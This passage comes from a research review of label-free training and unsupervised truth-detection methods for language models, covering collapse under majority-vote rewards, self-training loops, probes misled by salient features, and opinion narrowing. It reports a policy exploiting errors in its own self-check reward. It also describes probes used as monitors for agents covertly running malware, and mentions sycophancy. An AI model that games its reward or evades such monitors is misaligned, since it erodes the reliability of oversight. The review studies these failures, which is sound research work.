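Rahman and colleagues tested self-certainty and majority voting on Qwen and Llama models, using 1,024 problems from mathematics, science or graph puzzles. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting, so its stability in the other study doesn't seem to be general. Majority voting improved the mathematics-specialised Qwen model in both mathematics and science, but gave the other models no lasting gains. A general-purpose Qwen model with 3 billion parameters improved on science at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as its responses converged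 on a single output.

These conditions were easier than those a developer without reference answers would face, because the researchers had kept only problems that the model solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts. This removed the problems it always got wrong.

They trace the difference between models to how quickly the training reward stops rising. In a separate test with correct rewards and eight problems, the reward of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose for about 300 steps, and its MATH-500 accuracy improved by 29.7 points. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached its maximum reward after 55 steps and gained 10.8 points. Llama's responses were more varied, so a lack of variety wasn't the problem. But a model that judged the responses found that Llama's reasoning supported its correct answers less often, which suggests that it was memorising answers.

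The comparisons by He et al. are consistent with this. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned from the worked reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, still received correct rewards more than 80% of the time at the end of training. The figure for the ordinary Qwen2.5-1.5B was close to zero by step 200, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40. Rahman et al. likewise found that fine-tuning on worked reasoning helped a Llama model benefit from votes.

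All of this evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and most of the detailed results come from one model with 1.7 billion. The larger model collapsed sooner in both comparisons by size: Qwen3-4B well before Qwen3-1.7B, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama variant about 40 steps before its 3-billion-parameter counterpart. He et al. suspect that larger models fit bad rewards faster. However, two pairs of small models are weak evidence about much larger ones, and the collective model predicts that larger models should be safer if they start out more confident on the training problems.

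No study discussed here repeats these long runs on a much larger model. The nearest case is the assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, but its rewards came from a separate reward model that the developers had already trained on ICM's labels. The policy couldn't change those labels by becoming more consistent, as it can when the labels come from a vote among its own answers.

### Deciding when to stop

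If accuracy rises before it falls, a developer could stop training near the peak, but the peak is hard to find without labels. In their comparisons, Ye and colleagues reported collapsed methods by the version that scored best on a labelled validation set, which a developer with no answers couldn't have identified.

Agreement within each problem is a poor signal, because votes also became nearly unanimous in the stable runs on 32 problems. Variety across problems is more informative, because a model that is training well should converge on different answers to different questions. A sudden fall in the number of distinct answers would be a good reason to stop. But variety doesn't guarantee accuracy, as shown by the Transformer that ended up with balanced, meaningless answers, and the pseudo-labels may have been getting worse for some time before variety falls.

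A small labelled set would be more reliable. With 100 questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about five points, which is small enough to notice a collapse, though not to find the exact peak. *When Self-Belief Misleads* goes further and proposes acquiring true labels for some of the training questions.

He and colleagues also assess base models by how long they take to collapse. Their *Model Collapse Step* is the training step at which fewer than 1% of majority-vote rewards match the rewards that the correct answers would give. A model reaches it only when its answers to the same question are almost all identical and almost all wrong. Across seven Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary training with reference answers. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps, and measuring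 all seven took 5.6 times fewer tokens than training them with reference answers.

The paper says that this measure needs no ground truth, but calculating it requires comparing rewards with the correct answers. A version based on the variety of answers would not need them, though it would have to be tested separately. Seven models is also a small sample, and base models that start with poor formatting or weak mathematics could score badly on both measures for the same reason.

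Ye and colleagues try to prevent collapse instead. Their method, OM-GRPO, rewards each response according to the share of samples that give the same answer, but doesn't update the model on the answer tokens. The model therefore can't learn directly to write "2" in the answer box, and has to change the reasoning before it. Averaged over nine tests, Qwen2.5-7B scored 43.3% with this method, 41.4% with majority voting and 43.9% with reference answers. Training stayed stable on all three models they tried, the largest of which had about 7 billion parameters. But the method still rewards agreement, so reasoning that reliably leads to a common wrong answer would earn more than reasoning that leads to a less common correct one.

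### Checking answers instead of counting them

A reward from outside the model removes the feedback loop. A calculator checks answers the same way however confident the model becomes, and training doesn't change an existing text. He et al. argue that such rewards are the better way to scale up, and test the idea on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 2, 3 and 10 make 16 as 10 + 2 × 3. Finding the expression takes some search, but checking it is easy.

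In one experiment, Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were trained on 4,000 puzzles. Each model wrote an expression, then answered a second prompt that asked whether the expression was correct, and this answer was the reward. Both models became much more accurate than with mean log-probability as the reward. Around step 200, the self-checks became less accurate as the policy began to exploit mistakes in them. The self-checks then recovered and stayed right more than half of the time while true accuracy kept rising.

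An instruction-tuned version of the smaller model went from above 60% accuracy to above 80% with either of two checking prompts. The base version learned with only one of them.

He et al. count this as an external reward, but the model graded its own answers, so the reward was internal by the definitions used here. The result suggests that an internal reward can keep working when checking is much easier than solving, because the check is then a fresh calculation whose result can differ from the model's first answer. But the argument about an unchanging calculator doesn't apply to this experiment, and Countdown is an unusually favourable case, since checking a claim about, for example, the origin of life may be as hard as making it.

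### Repeated training on a model's own outputs

The same question arises when a model generates a whole dataset, trains on it, then generates another. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) repeated this process for five rounds with four code models. In each round, the model wrote programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on these for 3,000 steps. Some filters were fixed checks, such as whether a program compiles, and others used the model's own judgement. For example, the model might write 20,000 programs and keep the quarter it rated most clearly as "good" rather than "bad".

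The table gives the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt on HumanEval+, a programming test. For each type of filter, it shows the version that did best after five rounds.

| Model | Start | No filter | Fixed check | Own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, 1.1B | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5B | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| StarCoder2, 3B | 27.4 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
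| Code Llama, 7B | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 13.4 |

Every model lost more than a third of its original score, whichever filter it used. In the clearest failure, the model's ratings of its own programs rose while the programs got worse. A short proof shows where this leads. If the model accepts every program $c$ that it is likely to write for a task $x$ with the same probability $\kappa$, the accepted programs have the distribution

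$$\frac{\pi_\theta(c \mid x)\,\kappa}{\sum_{c'} \pi_\theta(c' \mid x)\,\kappa} = \pi_\theta(c \mid x),$$

which is what the model would have produced with no filter.

Song and colleagues conclude that stable training of this kind needs verification from outside the model. Their results only partly support this. Filtering by the model's own judgement did best on HumanEval+ for three of the four models, although on a second test, MBPP+, it did worse than no filter for three of them. The fixed checks were also weak substitutes for a verifier. With Qwen2.5-Coder, the compile check raised the share of runnable training programs from 33% to 90%, but a program that runs can still do the wrong thing. Filters that ran each program against tests of its task would test the conclusion more fairly.

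Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, report much less change. They gave models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, then repeatedly trained on the outputs and scored how strongly the trait appeared. The trait grew by their standard in only 12 of 270 series of training on model-written documents, which used models of up to 32 billion parameters. Usually it stayed the same or faded. The exceptions were also sensitive to small changes. In one case, the trait grew with 24 initial examples but almost vanished with 26.

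One study measured traits such as optimism, and the other measured programming ability, which can deteriorate while optimism stays constant. Most of the trait experiments also restarted each round from the original model, so only the new data carried over, whereas the code models kept the changes from earlier rounds.

This second difference seems to matter. When Roe and colleagues trained a model to prefer its latest outputs to those of the original model and kept the changes from each round, traits did grow reliably, sometimes to an extreme. When they restarted from the original model each round, the growth mostly disappeared. A fixed reference policy limits sharpening in a similar way. Repeating the code experiment with a fresh copy of the original model in each round would show how much of that decline comes from accumulated changes and how much from the generated programs.

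## What the methods learn when truth is hidden or absent

Most of the successes described so far came from favourable data. Shrivastava and colleagues call their own test conditions idealised, because true and false examples were about equally common, no other pattern stood out more than truth, and every example had a correct answer. A real unsolved problem might meet none of these conditions. Canavan and colleagues built datasets that each break one of them and tested a range of methods on each dataset.

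### The methods and their ceilings

All tests used Llama 3.1 base models, with 8 billion parameters for most datasets and 70 billion for the mixture of mathematics and politics. The model judged each statement without writing a chain of thought. Each method produced a truth score, which should be high for true statements and low for false ones.

| Method | Source of the truth score | Labels |
|---|---|---|
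| Direct prompting | Log-probability of "True" minus that of "False" | None |
| Bootstrapped prompting | The same, with the model's earlier answers as examples in the prompt | None |
| CCS | A probe that gives opposite answers to a question opposite scores | None |
| PCA (principal component analysis) | The direction in which the differences between paired hidden states vary most | None |
| Easy-to-hard probe | A probe trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger | Easy task only |
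| Ceilings | Prompt examples or a probe with correct labels for the task itself | Full |

Canavan and colleagues used bootstrapped prompting instead of ICM, which searches for labels that predict one another. Shrivastava and colleagues had found that bootstrapped prompting was about as accurate as ICM and needed much less compute.

The ceilings show what the same model can do with correct labels, so the gap below them measures how much performance is lost without them. The label-free runs also made some use of labels. The researchers took hidden states from the layer where CCS worked best on ordinary mathematics data, and they used labels to decide which end of each unsupervised probe's scale meant "true". Both choices help the methods, which makes their failures stronger evidence of their limits.

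### Patterns that stand out more than truth

One dataset paired a correct solution to each GSM8K problem with an incorrect one, and the task was to pick the correct solution. The researchers chose one solution in each pair at random and made it stand out. In one version, the prompt mentioned that a professor had given the same answer as that solution. In others, the solution had extra exclamation marks and question marks, or was in the past or future tense.

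The professor's agreement lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with the punctuation and within 2 points with the change of tense.

A loss of 10 points means that the added pattern decided a large share of the answers. Suppose a method is right on 85% of ordinary pairs, but on a share $f$ of the modified pairs it just follows the professor, who is right half the time. Its accuracy is then

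$$0.85(1-f) + 0.5f = 0.85 - 0.35f,$$

so a 10-point loss means that it follows the professor on about 29% of pairs.

Canavan and colleagues suggest that a professor's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. This is plausible, but they infer the salience from the same drop in accuracy that it is meant to explain. Relying on the professor's opinion may also be reasonable, because a professor's agreement is good evidence outside this dataset that an answer is right, and a model without labels has little evidence that this professor is guessing.

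That explanation doesn't apply to the next test, which used statements rated by the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each statement had one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method correctly followed the leaning labels. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, nearly every method still matched the leaning labels better than the factual ones. The only exceptions were ensembles of PCA probes, which combine the scores of many probes.

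ICM failed to find the hidden rule in the sun-poem test, where the prompt gave no hint of it. Here the prompt named the target feature. Farquhar and colleagues had already misled CCS with opinions they planted in the prompt, whereas these political leanings were already in the data.

Missing knowledge may explain some of this failure. An 8-billion-parameter model that answers immediately may be unable to determine whether a senator's claim about a budget is accurate, but it can easily identify which party would make it. If so, the method sorts claims by party because the model can't sort them by accuracy. Whatever the cause, the developer gets political labels presented as factual ones.

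A third dataset consisted of comments from news sites, and the prompt was to classify them by either toxicity or sexual explicitness. Even when the prompt specified explicitness, every method without correct labels for the task, except bootstrapped prompting, matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. The methods that avoided this failure on the political statements did not avoid it here, so a developer couldn't have chosen a safe method in advance.

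### Training sets with mostly one answer

Many uses of these methods involve looking for something rare, such as a malicious program among thousands of harmless ones. Rarity should be a serious problem for CCS and PCA, because they subtract the average "Yes" state from each "Yes" state, and likewise for "No".

A simple model shows what this does. Suppose the hidden state for "Yes, this solution is correct" is $\phi^+ = m + t\,v$, where $m$ is the same for every solution, $v$ is the direction that represents truth, and $t$ is $+1$ for a correct solution and $-1$ for a wrong one. If a share $c$ of the training solutions are correct, then subtracting the average leaves

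$$\hat\phi^+ = \big[t - (2c-1)\big]\,v.$$

The variance along the truth direction $v$ is proportional to $4c(1-c)$, where $c$ is the fraction of solutions that are correct. This factor is 1 when half the solutions are correct and about 0.04 when 99% are. When all of them are correct, it is zero, so the training data do not vary along $v$ and a probe would have to learn something else.

The formula gives the same prediction for training sets with only correct solutions and only wrong ones, but the experimental results differed. The researchers trained on one mixture at a time, then tested on both correct and wrong solutions. CCS and PCA did much worse when trained on only correct solutions than on a balanced set, as expected, but did as well as with the balanced set or better when trained on only wrong solutions.

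Canavan and colleagues call this surprising. One possible explanation is that wrong solutions differ in how wrong they look. A slip in the last line and a page of nonsense may lie at different points along the truth direction, which would leave enough variation for a probe to find that direction. Correct solutions may be more alike. Testing this explanation would require a separate experiment, for example with wrong solutions that all contain the same kind of slip.

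The result didn't carry over to a more realistic task, in which each example was a sequence of ten computer commands, written mostly by an AI agent. In the malicious sequences, the agent downloaded and ran a dummy malware file while appearing to work on something else. The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen safe sequence above a randomly chosen malicious one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

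When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method trained on them scored above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe wasn't trained on these sequences, so the imbalance couldn't affect it. It scored 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one, although CCS had scored 0.75 with the smaller model on balanced data.

The methods did poorly even on the balanced set, so imbalance was only part of the problem. Canavan and colleagues attribute this partly to features such as length. Safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths, so a method that sorts by length does not separate the two. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, an accidental clue that might have made the task easier than a real one.

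### Sums mixed with political claims

The test closest to the compulsory-voting example mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims from a collection of typically liberal and conservative statements. GPT-4o mini wrote a question for each claim, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms, and rewrote the claims so that nobody could mark them objectively right or wrong.

A good method would give correct solutions very high scores, wrong solutions very low scores, and political claims scores in the middle. Canavan and colleagues measured how well each method separated correct from wrong solutions, and also how widely it spread its scores on the two kinds of question. If $G$ is the set of mathematics scores and $P$ the set of political scores, then

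$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(G) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2},$$

where $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ are the average scores. The denominator is the variance of an equal mixture of the two sets. These invented scores show how the measure behaves:

| Behaviour | Mathematics scores | Political scores | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
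| Desired | Half at +1, half at −1 | Around 0, standard deviation 0.2 | 96% |
| Equally confident on both | Half at +1, half at −1 | Half at +1, half at −1 | 50% |
| Sorting by subject | Around +1, standard deviation 0.3 | Around −1, standard deviation 0.3 | 4% |

Every method without full labels had a relative confidence below 60%, although some separated correct from wrong solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. If the political and mathematical scores have the same average, a relative confidence of 60% means that the political scores are 82% as widely spread as the mathematical ones, and a lower value means that they are spread even more widely, so the methods were treating claims about gun rights much as they treated arithmetic.

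The methods went wrong in different ways. CCS mostly learned to tell mathematics from politics. An ensemble of PCA probes was weaker on the mathematics. Bootstrapped prompting did well on the mathematics but marked all the liberal answers as correct. Each round of bootstrapping puts the model's previous answers into the prompt as examples, so a slight political lean in the first round can become a clear pattern for the model to continue. The resulting labels are highly coherent, but a conservative model could have produced an equally coherent set with every political label reversed.

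The supervised probe, which the researchers trained with a target of 0.5 for every political claim, came close to the desired behaviour. The hidden states therefore contain enough information for a probe to treat the two kinds of question differently.

Canavan and colleagues accept that the mixture is artificial. School mathematics and political slogans look so different that some methods could sort examples by source. The ceiling has the same weakness, because a supervised probe could score well by recognising the subject without detecting which questions have answers. A harder dataset would keep the subject fixed. It might include both "Compulsory voting raises turnout" and "Voting should be compulsory", and ask for a confident score only on the factual claim. It could also include factual questions that nobody can yet answer, such as where life began. Canavan and colleagues had such questions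 in mind too, but used political claims as a substitute for them.

The study also left out methods that fine-tune the model, and it didn't let the model reason before answering. A model that could write a few sentences first might notice that a claim is a value judgement. So although the results show that a label-free method can do well on mathematics and still be overconfident about politics, they don't show that every such method must be.

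### Combining probes and adding easy labels

The researchers hoped that two additions would help. The first was to train a large collection of unsupervised probes, because one of them might find the truth even if another finds the wrong pattern. The second was to add a few labels from an easy task, which might help identify the right pattern when the unlabelled data contain several strong ones.

They combined up to 256 probes. In one version, each probe's vote counted positively if it agreed with the ensemble so far on more than half of the examples, and negatively otherwise. In another, a probe's weight depended on its AUROC on the number-comparison task, and a probe that scored 0.9 got about 55 times the weight of one that scored 0.5. A third method trained a single probe on both the CCS loss and the easy labels.

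The combined methods sometimes beat the others, but none did so reliably. Ensembles of PCA probes were robust to political leaning but not to toxicity. On the mixture of mathematics and politics, every combined method scored below 60%, as did the other methods.

Adding more easy labels can't expose a misleading pattern that never appears in the easy examples. Suppose a probe responds both to truth and to a professor's approval. The statements about which number is larger don't mention a professor, so the probe gets a perfect score on them. To reveal the problem, the easy examples would have to contain the misleading pattern too, and a developer can only ensure this for patterns they already suspect.

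### Whether opinions and styles narrow

Many models have already lost much of the range in their answers before any label-free training begins, which makes overconfidence on political claims matter more.

Ahmed and Elafifi (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, sampled eight answers to each of 120 open-ended prompts and grouped them by meaning. Their measure compares whole responses, so answers that share a template but differ in substance may count as the same. The largest group typically held 38% of the answers from a base model with 3 billion parameters and 97% of those from its instruction-tuned version. When they drew 64 answers to "Should I buy a horse?", 98% fell into one group.

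Voting helps little when the answers are this similar. Choosing the most typical answer improved open-ended responses by at most 0.30 points on a ten-point scale, across three small models, while the same method added 10 to 29 points of accuracy on mathematics. Raising the temperature made the answers more varied but lowered their quality by more than voting improved it.

Political answers show a similar pattern. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gave a model a short description of a person and asked it to answer opinion-poll questions as that person, 50 times for each combination of person and question. In 57 of 100 combinations, the model gave the same answer every time. A short description fits many people, and they would disagree with each other, though any one of them might be this consistent.

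Rewarding confidence has a stronger effect in the same direction. In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on good writing and then rewarded them for text to which the fine-tuned versions assigned high probability. Without a KL penalty, the best policy for this reward always picks the most probable next token. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, sampling in those proportions gives an average log-probability of −1.03, while always choosing the first gives −0.69. In practice, the entropy of the models' writing fell steadily, and some of it became repetitive.

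A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on literature and arts prompts still rose, from 63.1 to 64.6, with another language model as the judge. So narrower writing can still score well when the judge reads one piece at a time. But when three judge models picked out the best sentences in a large sample of texts, those sentences received a slightly lower average confidence reward than ordinary ones (−1.11 against −1.08).

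Their correction adds a bonus for words that are characteristic of good writing. If $\pi_s$ is the fine-tuned model and $\pi_b$ the model before fine-tuning, the reward for a token $y$ is

$$r(y) = \log \pi_s(y) + 3\,\big(1-\pi_s(y)\big)^2 \log\frac{\pi_s(y)}{\pi_b(y)}.$$

A safe word with a probability of 0.95 under the fine-tuned model and 0.94 under the original gets a reward of about −0.05. A distinctive word with a probability of 0.30 under the fine-tuned model and 0.05 under the original gets +1.43. With this reward, entropy fell more slowly and the literature score reached 67.8. But the method needs a collection of good writing, both for fine-tuning and as an extra response in each training group, so it still uses reference answers.

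Comparisons with professional writers give another reason to doubt that confidence is a good training target for stories. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) found that models' story continuations had two to four times lower entropy than human ones, and that higher uncertainty was correlated with better writing. The correlation was modest, so unpredictability alone wouldn't make a story good.

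Agreement can work better on tasks with less room for originality, such as translation, where a typical output is often a faithful one. In *Semantic Voting*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 translations or summaries, kept only the largest cluster, and trained the model to prefer its most typical member to its least typical one. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score for translating German rose from 16.4 to 20.2 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. Entropy minimisation cut the same score to 7.3, though it did well on some summaries. For the story about two brothers and a boat, Semantic Voting would discard the unusual drafts and then train against the least typical remaining one.

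None of these studies trained a model on its own votes about political questions. The closest evidence comes from *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which trained three base models on survey answers from two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mixed in proportions from 0% to 100%. When answering directly, all three models exaggerated the imbalance on questions covered in training. If 70% of the examples gave the Democratic answer, the model gave that answer more than 70% of the time.

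This exaggeration occurred even with supervised fine-tuning, whose loss should in theory preserve the proportions, and even when the researchers compared full probabilities instead of top answers. A model trained on fewer than 200 distinct questions may learn an overall lean across questions as well as the proportions for each one. The exaggeration was weakest when training ended with GRPO, and it mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. A majority-vote reward would probably cause more exaggeration, because it gives the minority answer no reward.

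The lean can also be hard to remove. Further supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced data restored an even split, but direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, needed data that clearly favoured the other side. Some sequences of training stages that included GRPO did not restore the balance with any data mixture.

Drift can strengthen, weaken or reverse the original lean. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) repeatedly trained models on generated political tweets. A moderate left-wing lean grew, a moderate right-wing lean reversed, and extreme leans in either direction shrank. Narrowing also occurs with rewards that aren't internal. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning made outputs more similar in meaning and style as the reward improved. But confidence and majority-vote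 rewards directly reward the narrowing itself.

Some researchers add a reward for variety. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) gives a higher reward to responses whose reasoning is unusual, but still ranks every response with the majority answer above all others. On compulsory voting, this would encourage many different arguments for the same side. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) reports that rewarding diversity also improved accuracy, but its accuracy reward checked each answer against the one expected for a given role, so the method needed reference answers.

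### Failures that give no sign of themselves

A developer who used a label-free method on political statements would not notice that it had learned political leaning instead of truth. The labels would be consistent, the scores confident and the training loss low, because political leaning satisfies these measures as well as truth does. Canavan and colleagues give the example of a method that looks for AI systems breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice. Nobody has labelled examples of such violations, so an inadequate detector could go unnoticed until something goes badly wrong.

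Mixing in some questions with known answers can show whether a method works on that kind of question, but not on others. Bootstrapped prompting would have passed such a check with mathematics questions, which it labelled well, even though it marked every liberal claim correct.

Other checks don't require reference answers. A developer could reverse the professor's opinion and see whether the label changes, or use the same method to label both factual accuracy and political leaning and compare the results. If the two sets of labels are nearly identical, at least one of them is wrong. These checks can expose a pattern the developer has thought of, but they would miss a feature that people can't detect.

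Models can also pick up a political lean from data that show no sign of it. Liu and colleagues found that smaller models adopted a larger model's political preferences by training on its outputs, even when those outputs contained no opinion questions.

For questions of preference, even a labelled test set gives less assurance than it seems to. In ICM's test of helpfulness, for instance, the "correct" answers were majority votes among four people. Suppose 60% of readers would prefer one of two responses. A panel of five random readers would choose the less popular response 32% of the time, and two such panels would agree only 57% of the time. A model that always chose the more popular response would therefore score 68% on pairs like this, and a higher score would mean only that it had predicted a particular panel better. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) objects more generally that the usual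 benchmarks assume a single point of view and so risk obscuring the differences between people.

Even careful raters disagree somewhat about open-ended answers. When Ahmed and Elafifi each scored 100 of them independently, their rankings correlated at 0.73. The sample covered the full range of quality, and agreement would probably be lower among the similar answers that a tuned model usually writes.

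Raters can also agree on a wrong answer. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) cites evidence that people, and the preference models trained on their judgements, sometimes choose a well-written response that agrees with the user over a correct one that disagrees. A label-free method that chose the correct response in such a pair would lose a point when scored against the raters' choice.
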